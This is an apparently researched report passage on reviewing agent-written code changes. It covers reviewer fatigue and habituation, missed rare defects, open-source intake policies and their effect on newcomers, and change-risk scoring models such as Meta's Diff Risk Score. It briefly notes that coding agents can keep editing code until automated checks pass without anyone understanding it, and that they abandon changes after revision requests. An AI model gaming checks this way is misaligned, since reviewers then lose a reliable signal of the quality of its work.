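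Reviewing code is quite different from watching the dial in Mackworth's experiment. The code stays on the screen until the reviewer finishes, and she can reread a line or take a break. Reviewing also takes active reasoning, which may tire people more than watching a dial but is less monotonous. Mackworth's experiment makes it plausible that reviewers' performance declines somewhat over time, but the half-hour he found is a poor guide to when a reviewer should stop.

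The experiment by Baum and colleagues is closer to the real task. Reviewers spent an average of 30 minutes on the first large change and found 3.7 defects, then spent 21 minutes on the second and found 3.0. They found slightly more defects per minute in the second review, so they seem to have found fewer overall because they stopped earlier, although the first minutes of any review may be the most productive. Most participants were volunteers working online. Review time fell less among those who took part at their own company, so paid reviewers may keep up their effort for longer.

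Reviewers' judgement could also decline more slowly, over months, as they get used to an agent's work and stop expecting trouble. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes on GitHub. Approvals rose from 30.1% of their earlier reviews to 36.8% of their later ones. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Yu and colleagues think habit is a better explanation than justified trust, because reviewers who merely trusted the agents more should have kept inspecting the code as closely.

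Reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more, which would explain the results nearly as well. The agents received updates during those months, and if the updates improved their code, it deserved more approvals and fewer comments. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell, which is evidence against reviewers having become more lenient in general. But the same pattern would appear if only the agents had improved.

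The best evidence for habit is that approvals followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two are hard to separate. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. Counting the defects that reviewers let through early and late would be much more informative.

### When serious defects are rare

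Suppose a security engineer has read 40 login changes this month and found nothing serious. She may read the next one less carefully, even if she isn't tired. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested a similar effect by asking people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled airport baggage scans. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten had a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

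If code reviewers behaved in the same way, triage would also help them catch a larger share of the harmful changes they read. In the earlier example, one change in a hundred is harmful, and the specialists can read 48 a week. If those 48 were chosen at random, the specialists would stop about one harmful change every three weeks at the 30% miss rate. If triage selected changes of which one in eight was harmful, they would see six harmful changes a week and stop five at the 16% miss rate. Most of that gain would come from better selection, but the rise in *r* from 70% to 84% would also contribute.

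The same effect would be a drawback of screening. If authors' self-review or an AI reviewer removes most of the harmful changes first, the specialist is more likely to miss the rest because they are rarer.

These figures may not carry over to code. People can usually recognise a tool when they look straight at it, but a reviewer can look straight at the new session length and see nothing wrong. The searchers also answered within seconds. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, because many misses were hasty key presses. Code reviewers have minutes and can usually withdraw an approval before the merge. They also find something minor to comment on in many changes.

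Still, reading code involves some visual search. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes an eye-tracking study by Uwano and colleagues in which reviewers first read through all the code and then examined individual lines. Those who cut the first reading short took longer to find the defect, and a later replication had similar results. A reviewer who assumes a change is harmless might well shorten that first reading, but neither study tested this.

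Experiments on code review usually can't show whether reviewers miss more defects when defects are rare, because they plant far too many. The large changes in the experiment by Baum and colleagues had nine or ten defects each, and one participant remarked that he rarely saw code that bad. The team say that researchers should study whether such high defect density is a problem. If rarity does matter, reviewers with a real queue probably find less than the 35% of defects found in that experiment.

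### How reviewers react to agent-written code

Agent-written changes may also pass review more easily because they look tidy. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, compared the quality of agents' code with the tone of reviewers' comments on it. They measured quality by redundancy, meaning new code that repeats what existing code already does. Redundancy makes later repairs harder because an engineer may fix one copy and miss the other.

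Agents often rewrite a function in different words, so searching for identical text would miss most of the repetition. The team used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions that do similar things get similar lists. Each change's score was the similarity of the closest match between any function it added and any function already in the codebase. On 617 changes from one project, agents' changes averaged 0.287 and people's averaged 0.153. Because the score uses only the closest match, a change that adds many functions has more chances of a high score, which could account for part of the gap.

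Huang and colleagues measured tone by running an emotion classifier on reviewers' comments from 3,858 changes across many projects. Comments on agents' changes were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted. They were also more often sad, although the paper summarizes them as "neutral or positive". The classifier was trained on general English, so it may misread technical discussion.

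The paper suggests that plausible-looking code may make reviewers less vigilant, but it doesn't test this, because the team did not check whether reviewers had noticed the repeated code. Reviewers' calm tone is also weak evidence of inattention, since there is little point in getting angry with an agent. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 27% of reviewers said that at least half the time they ran into code that reimplements existing functions, so they notice some of it.

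Developers give differing accounts of how reviewers respond to code. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which draws on developers' published comments, one developer says that reviewers approve code faster when it "looks professional". Other developers treat AI-written code with particular suspicion. Another says that reading it for a few hours is more draining than writing code for twice as long. These accounts could all be true, either of different reviewers or of the same reviewer on different days.

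### Which limits the evidence supports

The best-known numerical limits on reviewers' workload come from *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (Cohen, 2006), a book published by SmartBear. It reports on 2,500 reviews by 50 programmers at Cisco, covering 3.2 million lines of code over ten months. SmartBear advises reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. The programmers used SmartBear's review tool, so the company had a commercial interest in the results.

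The Cisco study also has a weakness unrelated to its funding. It measured defects found per thousand lines, but not how many defects the code contained. Finding one defect in a 20-line change gives a rate of 50 per thousand lines, while finding one in a 400-line change gives 2.5. The rate can therefore fall as changes get larger, even if reviewers are equally good at reviewing small and large changes.

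The experiment by Baum and colleagues avoids this problem and supports keeping changes small, but it doesn't support a cut-off at 400 lines. Reviewers found 35% of the defects in each of the two large changes, although one was twice as long as the other. Much of the drop in detection may therefore happen between 31 and 233 lines, well below 400. Two large changes are too few to show exactly where it happens, and complexity probably matters as much as length.

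A limit on lines per hour is a rule of thumb. Reviewers in the same experiment read the 490-line change at about 1,230 lines an hour and the 233-line change at about 520, yet found the same share of defects in each. The longer change included a lot of code that had only been moved, which is quick to read. Enforcing 500 lines an hour would waste specialists' time on changes like that. A two-line change to a security setting, however, might need half an hour.

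The limit of 60 to 90 minutes is also a rule of thumb. It is close to what the other two limits imply, since 400 lines at 300 to 500 lines an hour takes 48 to 80 minutes. None of these code-review studies compared sessions of different lengths. Because reviewers cut their second long review short, it seems sensible to leave a gap between long reviews, though that experiment did not test whether a break helps. The results on file order give slightly better support for showing the riskiest file first, which is another simple precaution.

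No study here supports a particular number of reviews per day. The Mozilla data suggest that load matters but not where to set a limit, and the right number surely depends on the changes being reviewed. The 48 reviews a week in the earlier example are an assumption. A company can check its own number by comparing the defects specialists miss in busy and quiet weeks, if it has some way to find out what they missed.

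## Screening submissions before an expert reads them

A company that doesn't know how many reviews a specialist can do well can still control which changes reach her. The first filter checks whether a change is ready for human review. A change is ready if it is complete and small enough to follow, its purpose is clear, and somebody will answer questions about it. A change that isn't ready goes back to its author before the specialist opens it.

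Readiness is different from correctness, because a carefully prepared change can still be wrong and reviewers can struggle with a correct change that nobody explained.

### Effort and risk

Review effort is the human time and the number of exchanges that a change needs before a decision. It can differ greatly from the change's risk. Suppose an agent renames a function and updates the 60 test files that use it. A reviewer may need an hour to page through them, but if the agent missed a file, a test fails at once and somebody fixes it that afternoon. The two-line session-length change takes a minute to approve, but it lets a thief with a stolen token use a customer's account all day.

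In the formula for what a review is worth, *p* × *c* × *r* / *t*, effort is *t*, while risk depends on *p* and *c*. A team can use a prediction of effort to decide which changes to send back for splitting and how much reviewing time to set aside. But a change that is quick to review isn't necessarily safe, so the team also needs an estimate of harm, which the next section covers.

### Predicting effort at submission

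Two studies from 2026 tried to predict effort from what is visible when a change arrives. Both used AIDev, a public dataset that Li and colleagues built from GitHub. Its first version holds 456,535 agent-written changes from 61,453 repositories, up to 22 June 2025. The team searched for traces that agents leave, such as branch names beginning with "codex/", the account of the agent Devin, or a line crediting Claude as co-author. For each change, the dataset records the edits to each file, the reviews and comments, and a timeline of events. It misses changes from agents that leave no trace, and OpenAI's Codex wrote 90% of the changes in the first version. Today's agents are also far more capable than those of mid-2025.

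Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, used 33,707 agent-written changes from the dataset. They added up the reviews and comments on each change and labelled the top fifth "high cost". Then they trained a model made of many small decision trees to pick these out from information available at submission:

- the lines added and deleted, the number of files, and how widely the edits are spread
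- the types of file, such as tests or settings for the automated checks
- the programming language and the agent
- the length of the description, and whether it contains words such as "plan:" or "steps:"

The model reached an AUC of 0.96. AUC stands for "area under the curve", and it is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen high-effort change a higher score than a randomly chosen other change. With three high-effort changes and five others, there are 15 such pairs. If the model orders 14 of them correctly, the AUC is 14/15, or 0.93. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. (The curve itself plots the share of high-effort changes flagged against the share of other changes flagged, as the threshold for flagging moves.)

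AUC describes the whole ranking, so it doesn't show what happens at the threshold a team chooses. Dao and colleagues also report that flagging the top fifth of changes catches 69% of the high-effort ones. If 120 of a company's 600 weekly changes were high-effort, the company would flag 120 changes, including 83 of the high-effort ones, and miss the other 37 high-effort changes.

The number of changed lines alone reaches an AUC of 0.93. All the other inputs together add less than 0.03, so a team could get most of the benefit by sorting its queue by size. The other inputs help more when changes are of similar size. Among changes of 124 to 324 lines, half of those selected by the full model were high-effort, compared with a third of those selected by size alone.

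A high AUC can be misleading when high-effort changes are rare. The model ranked changes under 51 lines well, also with an AUC of 0.96, but only 3.5% of those it flagged were high-effort. It flagged a fifth of these small changes, while the figures imply that fewer than 1% needed much effort, so most of the flags were bound to be false alarms.

The measure of effort is a bigger problem than the model. Comments don't show how long reviewers spent on a change, and projects merged 28% of these changes within a minute of submission. Some developers presumably read the code in the agent's own interface first, and others may not have read it at all, but the recorded effort is close to zero in both cases. The model may therefore learn which changes people discuss rather than which changes need discussion. At a company whose reviewers already skim, it would learn to treat the skimmed changes as easy.

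### New repositories and new agents

The AUC of 0.96 comes from training on the earliest 80% of changes and testing on the latest 20%, so the same projects can appear in both sets. When Dao and colleagues tested the model on repositories it had not seen in training, the AUC fell to 0.83. The AUC for size alone fell further, from 0.93 to 0.65.

This is probably good evidence that the extra inputs matter in an unfamiliar project. Sorting by size doesn't depend on training data, so the fall in that baseline can't come from a failure to learn about new repositories. The second test must have contained a different and harder mix of changes, which probably explains part of the full model's fall too. A project that installs such a model without training it on its own history should still expect a score nearer 0.83 than 0.96. At 0.83, the model puts about one pair in six in the wrong order.

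To test the model on new agents, the team left out one agent at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one. They report AUCs above 0.95 but don't give separate figures for each agent. The agents all date from the same period, so this doesn't show that the model would work on agents released a year later. The team recommends monitoring and retraining.

Dao and colleagues suggest flagging changes with more than 500 added lines, quickly rejecting complex changes without a plan, and closing changes whose author hasn't responded in 14 days. The rule about plans is the weakest because the model detects plans by keywords. Any developer can tell an agent to put "plan:" at the top of every description, and then the keyword no longer separates changes that have a plan from those that don't. Dao and colleagues also emphasize that agents abandon changes once a reviewer asks for revisions,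 but they counted this in only 3.8% of the 2,364 changes that received human feedback.

The second study is less encouraging. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) used both human and agent changes from AIDev. Its inputs were similar but also included the project's popularity, the hour and weekday of submission, and a rough label for the type of task.

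They first predicted whether a project would merge each change. Their best model reached an F1 score of 0.958, barely higher than a program would get by always answering "merged". F1 combines the share of predicted merges that happened with the share of actual merges that the model predicted. Projects merged 91.8% of the changes, so a program that always answers "merged" is right 91.8% of the time and never misses a merge. Its F1 is 2 × 0.918 × 1 / (0.918 + 1), or 0.957. The model's AUC of 0.68 shows that it had learned only a little about which changes projects reject.

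Predictions of effort were also weak. The model accounted for 20% of the variation in the number of review comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge. Pansuriya and colleagues point out that a large routine change can go through with little discussion, while a small one can raise a design question that takes days to settle. Time to merge also depends on who is available, which wasn't an input to the model. Because the researchers split the data at random, changes from the same project could be in both the training and test sets, so the results might be worse on unfamiliar projects.

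The two studies are compatible because it is much easier to tell a 3,000-line change from a ten-line one than to predict whether a change will get two comments or five. Current evidence supports roughly sorting changes into "probably slow" and "probably quick", but not planning a specialist's week from predicted effort. Line count provides most of the information needed for that sort.

### What reviewers want before they start

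None of these inputs shows whether anyone understands the change. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about this and other conditions for starting a review. They recruited through projects with known agent activity, other established open-source projects and LinkedIn. About 78% of respondents had reviewed at least ten changes they considered mostly AI-written.

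Of the reviewers surveyed, 66.5% want the automated checks to pass before they review an AI-generated change, and 57% want a clear description of its purpose. Another condition, cited by 42%, is evidence that a known person will maintain the code afterwards. Only 19% apply the same entry conditions regardless of who or what wrote the change. The most common reason for putting off a review is a vague, generic description (65%), followed by a very large change that nobody has split up and a change in behaviour without tests (51% each). A third put off reviewing if the contributor hasn't answered earlier comments.

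A change worth reviewing has a limited scope, a reason that makes sense for the project, evidence of testing, a contributor who replies, and someone responsible for it after the merge. Most of these criteria would help with human-written changes too. They matter more with agents because a fluent description used to be evidence that its author had thought about the code, and an agent can now produce one in seconds.

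The same survey is the basis of Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, which compares what reviewers accept as evidence for human-written and AI-written changes. It is a second set of questions to the same 239 people, so it can't independently confirm the first paper. The table combines results from both; its last row comes from *Who Pays the Review Cost?*

| Reviewers' answers | Human-written | AI-written |
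|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behaviour most often settle approval | 41% | 24% |
| Their own reasoning through critical cases most often settles it | 29% | 55% |
| Would block approval while part of the change stays uncertain | 19% | 44% |
| Would stop reviewing if ownership were unclear | 15% | 29% |
| Would accept a restructuring that passes its checks, without further explanation | 52% | 20% |

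The first two rows are the most important for screening. Reviewers run or inspect tests more often when AI wrote the change (65% against 52%), yet they are less willing to approve it based on tests. That is sensible if the agent also wrote or edited the tests, as it did for the session-length change. But if approval depends on the reviewer's own reasoning, screening can't spare her that work and can only make sure she does it for changes that deserve it.

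The true gaps are probably smaller than the table shows. Respondents always answered about human-written changes first, which encourages them to contrast the two, and the AI version of the question behind the last row emphasized explanation more. The answers are also unverified self-reports. Rahman and colleagues mention an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as human or AI work. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

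Respondents were about twice as likely to want the statement "I can explain and maintain this change" when AI wrote the code (34% against 16%). Interest in a named maintenance owner barely differed (13% against 14%), so adding a name field to the submission form would apparently not give them what they are missing.

### The rules projects use

Open-source projects have had to turn such preferences into rules because anyone can submit a change. In May, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found 118 policies on AI use among 1,000 popular GitHub repositories. A larger study in September, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026), found policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular active repositories and added 36 from other well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281 policies, 83% permit or encourage AI-assisted code and 15%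 forbid it. The policies usually also set conditions. Both studies cover only written policies, so they don't show how strictly maintainers enforce them.

Self-review is the most common condition. About two-thirds of the policies require substantial human involvement, which usually means that the contributor has read and tested the code and can explain it. This is efficient because the contributor already knows what the agent was supposed to do, while a reviewer would have to work it out. But maintainers can't see whether the contributor reviewed the code. They can ask a question about it, but that takes their time, and the contributor can pass the question to the agent. Vitest, a testing tool, has a version that takes less of its maintainers' time. They label submissions that seem fully automated and close them after three days unless a real person responds.

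Automated checks take none of a reviewer's time. For *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) asked 229 open-source practitioners which of 11 remedies they would probably adopt, and 73% chose stricter automated checks, more than chose any other remedy. Popular remedies aren't necessarily effective, and the same is true of the review strategies that reviewers ranked in the *Level Up!* survey. An agent can keep editing until the checks pass, so a pass is weak evidence that anybody understood the resulting code.

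Size limits have better support, since reviewers find a larger share of the defects in small changes. But the limits can also block work that has to be large, such as replacing a function everywhere at once. Dao and colleagues suggest exceptions for changes linked to an existing issue (a recorded bug or request). After receiving unrequested AI-written features of 1,000 lines, the maintainers of the documentation tool Docusaurus now require contributors to get the team's agreement before any significant change, which lets the team decline it before there is any code to read.

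Nearly half of the policies (49%) require contributors to disclose AI use, some with a line in the commit naming the tool. The Python library Requests requires contributors to remove such lines and take responsibility for all the code themselves. The database ClickHouse doesn't ask for disclosure and compares AI to a keyboard. Disclosure can prompt a reviewer to ask who has read the code, although the experiment on labels makes it doubtful that a label alone improves her decision. Disclosure also depends on honesty, and contributors will stop admitting AI use if admitting it gets their changes rejected. The JavaScript runtime Deno promises no penalty for using AI but rejects changes on suspicion of undisclosed use. Since nobody can reliably detect AI authorship, some of those suspicions will be wrong.

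Limits on open submissions directly cap the length of the review queue. According to Hora and colleagues, the coding agent project Kilo Code asks contributors to "open no more than three PRs at a time", especially if they are new. With 20 active contributors, such a limit keeps the queue to 60 changes, which is six days' work for a team that completes ten reviews a day. Contributors who reach the limit can submit more only as reviewers finish, so submissions slow down when review does. Any further changes wait on the contributors' machines, which gives contributors a reason to choose their best three.

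A limit per person doesn't stop a flood of submissions from many accounts that each submit once. It also conflicts with a size limit. If changes are limited to 400 lines, a contributor has to split a 1,200-line change into three parts, which use up the whole allowance at Kilo Code. Only three of the 281 policies limit the number of submissions, so there is little experience to learn from. Companies can also limit submissions from agents, and Meta has daily caps on automated sources (discussed later under automatic approval).

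The most drastic rule is to let only existing collaborators submit changes. PocketBase, a package for building the server side of apps, has done this temporarily, citing "LLM spam" in its policy. Others can still describe a problem and link to a fix in their own copy of the code, so a maintainer can pick up a good idea without having to process every submission.

Projects more often threaten to close individual submissions than to impose bans. Of the 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions that Hora and colleagues counted, 91 were closing a change with little or no review, and 39 were bans. The Ghostty terminal project allows AI use if contributors disclose it and understand all the code, but it puts people who submit bad AI-written work on a public list that other projects can consult.

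### The burden on newcomers

Such rules could hurt people who have done nothing wrong. When a change looks odd, reviewers ask a regular contributor about it but may close a stranger's submission. Open-source projects also depend on first-time contributors, some of whom may later become maintainers.

Afroz and colleagues looked for signs of this in 294 widely used repositories, with 1.2 million changes submitted from 2023 to 2025. They fitted a model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024 and compared its projection for 2025 with what happened. Projects merged changes from one-time contributors 18% less often than projected, a drop of about nine percentage points, from roughly one change in two to two in five. For repeat contributors, the merge rate was 3.5% below the projection.

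This doesn't show that intake rules shut newcomers out, because Afroz and colleagues didn't observe who used AI or compare projects with and without particular rules. One-time contributors may have submitted worse changes, or maintainers may have lost patience with all of them. The much larger drop for one-time contributors is probably real, but the 18% figure is too precise. The overall merge rate fell by only 1%, less than for either group, although the mix of the two groups barely changed. An average can't fall by less than both of its parts under those conditions, so the separately fitted projections must be inconsistent with each other.

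These repositories received about 520 more changes a week than projected, and one-time contributors submitted only about 25 of the extra ones. A project that shuts out first-time contributors to reduce its queue is therefore probably leaving most of the increase untouched. The rest didn't all come from trusted regulars, though, because "recurring" here includes anybody who contributed twice. A newcomer's change may also take longer to review. A limit on open submissions at least applies to the people who submit a lot.

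Maintainers have a strong case for screening submissions. The data-transfer tool curl used to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Afroz and colleagues describe how the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, so a security specialist had to read 20 to 30 reports, on average, to find a real flaw. The project ended the programme in January 2026. Unscreened code changes create the same problem as these bug reports, and the people who have to read them are often volunteers.

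The harm from closing a project to outside contributors is harder to see. Afroz and colleagues argue that a project can look stable for years while its supply of future maintainers runs out. That is plausible, but their data end too soon to test it. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier studies that give mixed evidence. Casual contributors were 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made under 2% of the commits, so a project loses little code by turning them away. However, about 30% of surveyed contributors whose changes hadn't been accepted said that the experience had discouraged them.

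Reviewers say they would be gentler than the written policies. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 56% of respondents would first ask a newcomer whose change looks like careless AI output to show that they understand it, and 13% would close apparently unmodified AI output. This difference from the policies may arise because respondents gave the answer that sounds kinder, or because the projects with closure rules have the worst queues. Over 80% said a professional response to feedback would strongly influence their judgment of credibility, and about as many said the same of testing evidence, but only 23% said so of an active GitHub profile.

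That suggests it is reasonable to judge an intake rule by whether a competent stranger can satisfy it today. She can run the tests, keep the change small, explain it and answer a question, but she can't satisfy a rule that requires her to already be a collaborator. Even the rules she can satisfy take time, and they will be harder for someone who is learning or who writes English poorly, so a project that rejects a submission should at least explain what is missing and how to resubmit. The project can check whether its rules work this way by counting how many newcomers return after a rejection and get something merged. It can also have a maintainer read a few randomly chosen submissions that were rejected under the rules.

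## Estimating the risk that a change will cause harm

The session-length change would pass nearly all of these intake rules. It is two lines long, its purpose is clear, its checks pass, and the engineer who asked for it will answer questions. The company needs some sign that the change could do harm in order to send it to a login specialist. One possible sign is a risk score, a model's estimate or ranking of how likely a change is to cause harm after the merge. Companies were building such models long before coding agents existed.

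### Building a score from past changes

Engineers label past changes as harmful or harmless based on their known consequences. They then fit a model that predicts these labels from features available when the author submitted the change, and use it to rank new changes by risk. Typical features are the size of the change, the number of files it touches, past problems in those files and the author's experience. Newer models also use the text of the change.

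A common choice is logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). Suppose every change starts at −6.2, which corresponds to a 0.2% chance of harm. A past incident in one of the files adds 1.2, an author who is new to the code adds 0.5, and each doubling of the number of files adds 0.3. With these invented weights, a newcomer's 12-file change to code with a past incident gets a total of about −3.4, or a 3% chance of harm. The session-length change, which edits a setting and its test, gets only −5.9, or 0.3%, because the model has no feature related to tokens.

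In 2000, Mockus and Weiss built an early model for the software of a telephone switch. It predicted whether a requested modification would introduce a defect, using factors including the number of subsystems and files it touched and the lines it added. More experienced programmers were significantly less likely to introduce a defect. In *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (2000), Graves, Karr and colleagues used only what was known in March 1994 to predict faults in whole modules of code over the next two years. Once they had accounted for how often a module had changed, its length added nothing useful to the predictions. This is a good reason to include a file's history in a risk score.

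*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to more than 250,000 changes in six open-source and five commercial projects. The study used 14 features, including whether the change was itself a bug fix, how recently anyone had edited the files, and how evenly the edits were spread. For most projects, it labelled changes using an algorithm that traces each bug fix back to the change that last edited the same lines, as the Mozilla study of reviewers' workload did.

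### Recall, precision and base rates

Recall is the share of harmful changes that a score flags, and precision is the share of flagged changes that are harmful. Evaluating a score requires both, because flagging every change gives perfect recall and flagging only one obviously harmful change gives perfect precision. The base rate is the share of all changes that are harmful.

In open-source projects where about 20% of changes introduced a defect, Kamei and colleagues' model had a recall of 67% and a precision of 37%. The average project received 9.4 changes a day, of which 1.9 introduced a defect. The model would flag 3.4 changes a day, 1.3 of them correctly. Developers would check about two harmless changes a day, which seems reasonable. In a commercial project where 2.5% of changes introduced a defect, precision was very low.

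The paper also reports that the model classified 68% of changes correctly across all projects. As with the merge predictions, that figure means little, because a program that never flagged anything would correctly classify 80% of changes in the open-source projects.

### Defects found for a fixed amount of reading

Recall and precision don't account for the extra effort of checking a 2,000-line change rather than a two-line one. Effort-aware evaluation measures how many harmful changes a reviewer would find by reading a fixed amount of code. Kamei and colleagues set that amount at 20% of all modified lines. When they ranked changes by predicted probability of a defect, the changes within that limit included only 5% of the harmful changes in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones. Reading changes in random order would have covered about 20%.

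The ranking did so badly because large changes are more likely to contain a defect, so a few of them ranked first and used up the reading allowance. The team then trained a model to predict defects per modified line. With the same amount of reading, the new model's ranking covered 28% of harmful changes in the open-source projects and 43% in the commercial ones. In the commercial projects, changes with edits spread widely across the code were more likely to be harmful but had fewer expected defects per modified line.

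This also explains why a simple rule, reading the shortest changes first, has been hard to beat on this measure. Suppose a 400-line change has a 40% chance of containing a defect and a 20-line change has a 5% chance. A reviewer who misses nothing would find 0.4 defects on average by reading the large change, and one by reading twenty small changes with the same total number of lines. The risk per change rises with size, but more slowly than the amount of reading, so reviewers find more defects per line by starting with short changes, and the rule needs no training data.

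That advantage depends on measuring effort in lines, but a reviewer also has to work out what each change is for. If that takes five minutes per change, and she then reads ten lines a minute, the large change takes 45 minutes. In the same time she could review about six of the small ones and find 0.32 defects on average, fewer than the 0.4 in the large change. Kamei and colleagues also gave every defect the same weight. Reviewing the shortest changes first would put the session-length change near the top of the queue, but it would put every corrected spelling mistake there too.

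### Language models that read the change

Meta began scoring the risk of code changes so that it could relax code freezes, which are periods such as the Black Friday sales when the company holds back changes to avoid failures. At first, release engineers chose which changes to hold back. Later, experts kept lists of risky files, but the lists took constant work and blocked harmless edits, such as a new comment in a risky file. Meta then replaced the lists with a logistic regression that used about a dozen features, which engineers picked from nearly 100. The features included past incidents in the same file or folder and whether the code belonged to a critical service.

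The regression still couldn't distinguish comments from working code. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, therefore trained language models on each change's title, test plan and edited code. Each training example ended with a 1 if the change had caused a production incident and a 0 if it hadn't. The risk score for a new change is the probability that the model assigns to a 1 coming next.

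The labels were better than those in most earlier research, because specialists at Meta investigate each incident and identify its cause by hand. The team trained the models on changes from January 2022 to May 2023 and tested them on 181,052 changes from July to October 2023, of which 305 had caused incidents. The table shows what share of those incidents each model would have caught, with the approximate number in brackets.

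| Share of changes flagged | Logistic regression | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% (57) | 26.2% (80) |
| 10% | 27.9% (85) | 42.3% (129) |
| 50% | 84.6% (258) | 88.5% (270) |

When each model flagged 10% of changes, the language model caught 44 more incidents than the existing regression, a difference too large to attribute to chance. At 50%, it caught 12 more, which could be chance. The language model also did better in a second part of Meta whose code was not in its training data. When each model flagged 10% of changes there, the language model caught 39.4% of 160 incidents and the regression caught 26.3%.

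Language models did worse than the regression when Abreu and colleagues skipped the training on incidents and attached a small classifier instead. The best model had also learned from Meta's past changes before it was trained on incidents, and it beat a model more than twice its size that had learned mostly from finished code. Both were built on Llama 2, which is now several generations old, so the study is better evidence that reading the change helps than of how well a current model would do.

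A score like this ranks changes but doesn't directly supply *p*, the probability of harm in the formula for what a review is worth. Because incidents were rare, the team trained on five harmless changes for every harmful one, when the real ratio was more than 400 to one. A model that learned the training proportions accurately would estimate a 50% risk for a change whose true risk was about 1%. To compare expected losses, a company has to correct for this and then check the corrected probabilities against actual incidents.

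### What flagging one change in ten achieves

Meta calls its model the Diff Risk Score. In August 2025, Meta counted 19 uses for its risk tools on its engineering blog, including choosing which tests to run and who should review a change. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company also uses the score to help decide which changes can merge without human review, which a later section covers. According to the paper, the model aims to catch as many harmful changes as possible for a given share of changes flagged. The paper gives the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause production incidents. It doesn't describe a test behind that example, but 60% is a plausible improvement on the 42.3% from 2024.

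Suppose 20 of 10,000 changes are harmful, close to the rate that Abreu and colleagues found. The score flags 1,000 changes, including 12 of the harmful ones. The other eight are among the 9,000 it doesn't flag. The last two columns assume that a specialist spends half an hour on each change she reads and stops 80% of the harmful ones.

| Group | Changes | Harmful | Rate | Hours to review all | Hours per harmful change stopped |
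|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 83 | 500 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 8 | 1 in 1,125 | 4,500 | 703 |
| All | 10,000 | 20 | 1 in 500 | 5,000 | 313 |

A specialist who reads the changes flagged by the score finds about six times as many harmful ones per hour as she would by reading at random, but she still reads 82 harmless changes for each harmful one. The example in the first section needed a selection in which one change in eight was harmful. To reach that rate, the same 12 harmful changes would have to be among only 96 flagged changes, not 1,000.

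Precision here is 1.2%, and no model could do much better while flagging 10% of changes, because only 0.2% of changes are harmful. Precision equals recall × base rate / share flagged, so even perfect recall would raise it only to 1 × 0.002 / 0.1, or 2%. The four specialists in the earlier example also couldn't review every flagged change. At 600 changes a week, 10,000 changes take nearly 17 weeks to arrive, and 1,000 of them are flagged. In that time the specialists have 400 hours for review, enough for 800 changes.

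The figures are very different when the base rate is higher. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a risk score at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, where about 5% of commits have caused incidents. On past data from 2024, the score had a precision of 92.6% and a recall of 78.8%. If 5% of commits are harmful, 1,000 commits would include 50 harmful ones, and the score would flag about 43 commits, 39 of them correctly. Precision in daily use would be lower if the test data contained a larger share of harmful commits than engineers normally submit. The team had not yet tried the score during live events.

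The 9,000 unflagged changes are much safer than the rest, but they contain 40% of the harm. Eight incidents got through while people were reviewing these changes, so more should be expected if review stops. If reviewers had been stopping a third of the harmful changes in this group, there were originally 12, and all 12 would get through without review.

A percentile threshold can also hide a general rise in risk. According to Adams and colleagues, Meta expresses the risk score as a percentile, so a threshold of P50 admits the safest half of changes, however dangerous they are. If agents' changes all became twice as likely to cause incidents, the same share would qualify and would cause twice as many incidents. A company would notice the rise only if it tracked incidents among the changes below its threshold.

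### Wrong labels and missing examples

The algorithm that traces bug fixes can easily identify the wrong change as the cause. Suppose a thief uses a stolen token, and engineers respond by adding code for canceling tokens to the login service, without changing the session length. The algorithm would trace the problem to the last edit of the surrounding login code, or to no change if the fix only added lines. The session-length change would stay in the training data labeled as harmless, and the next model would learn to rate such edits as safe.

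Investigators would probably do better, but an incident can have more than one cause. The token design and the long sessions were dangerous only in combination, so a label that names only one of these changes teaches the model only half of the cause. If nobody notices the theft, neither change is labeled. A later section discusses how to find unrecorded harm.

Severe harms are hard to predict even with perfect labels because there are so few examples. Meta's training data contained 1,981 changes that had caused incidents. If three of those involved stolen logins, a model could learn very little from them about that kind of incident. Kamei et al. and Abreu et al. both counted each harmful change once, however much damage it did. A risk score could therefore catch 60% of incidents and still miss the worst one of the year. The next section covers how to weigh risk by the size of the loss and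 the time a review takes.

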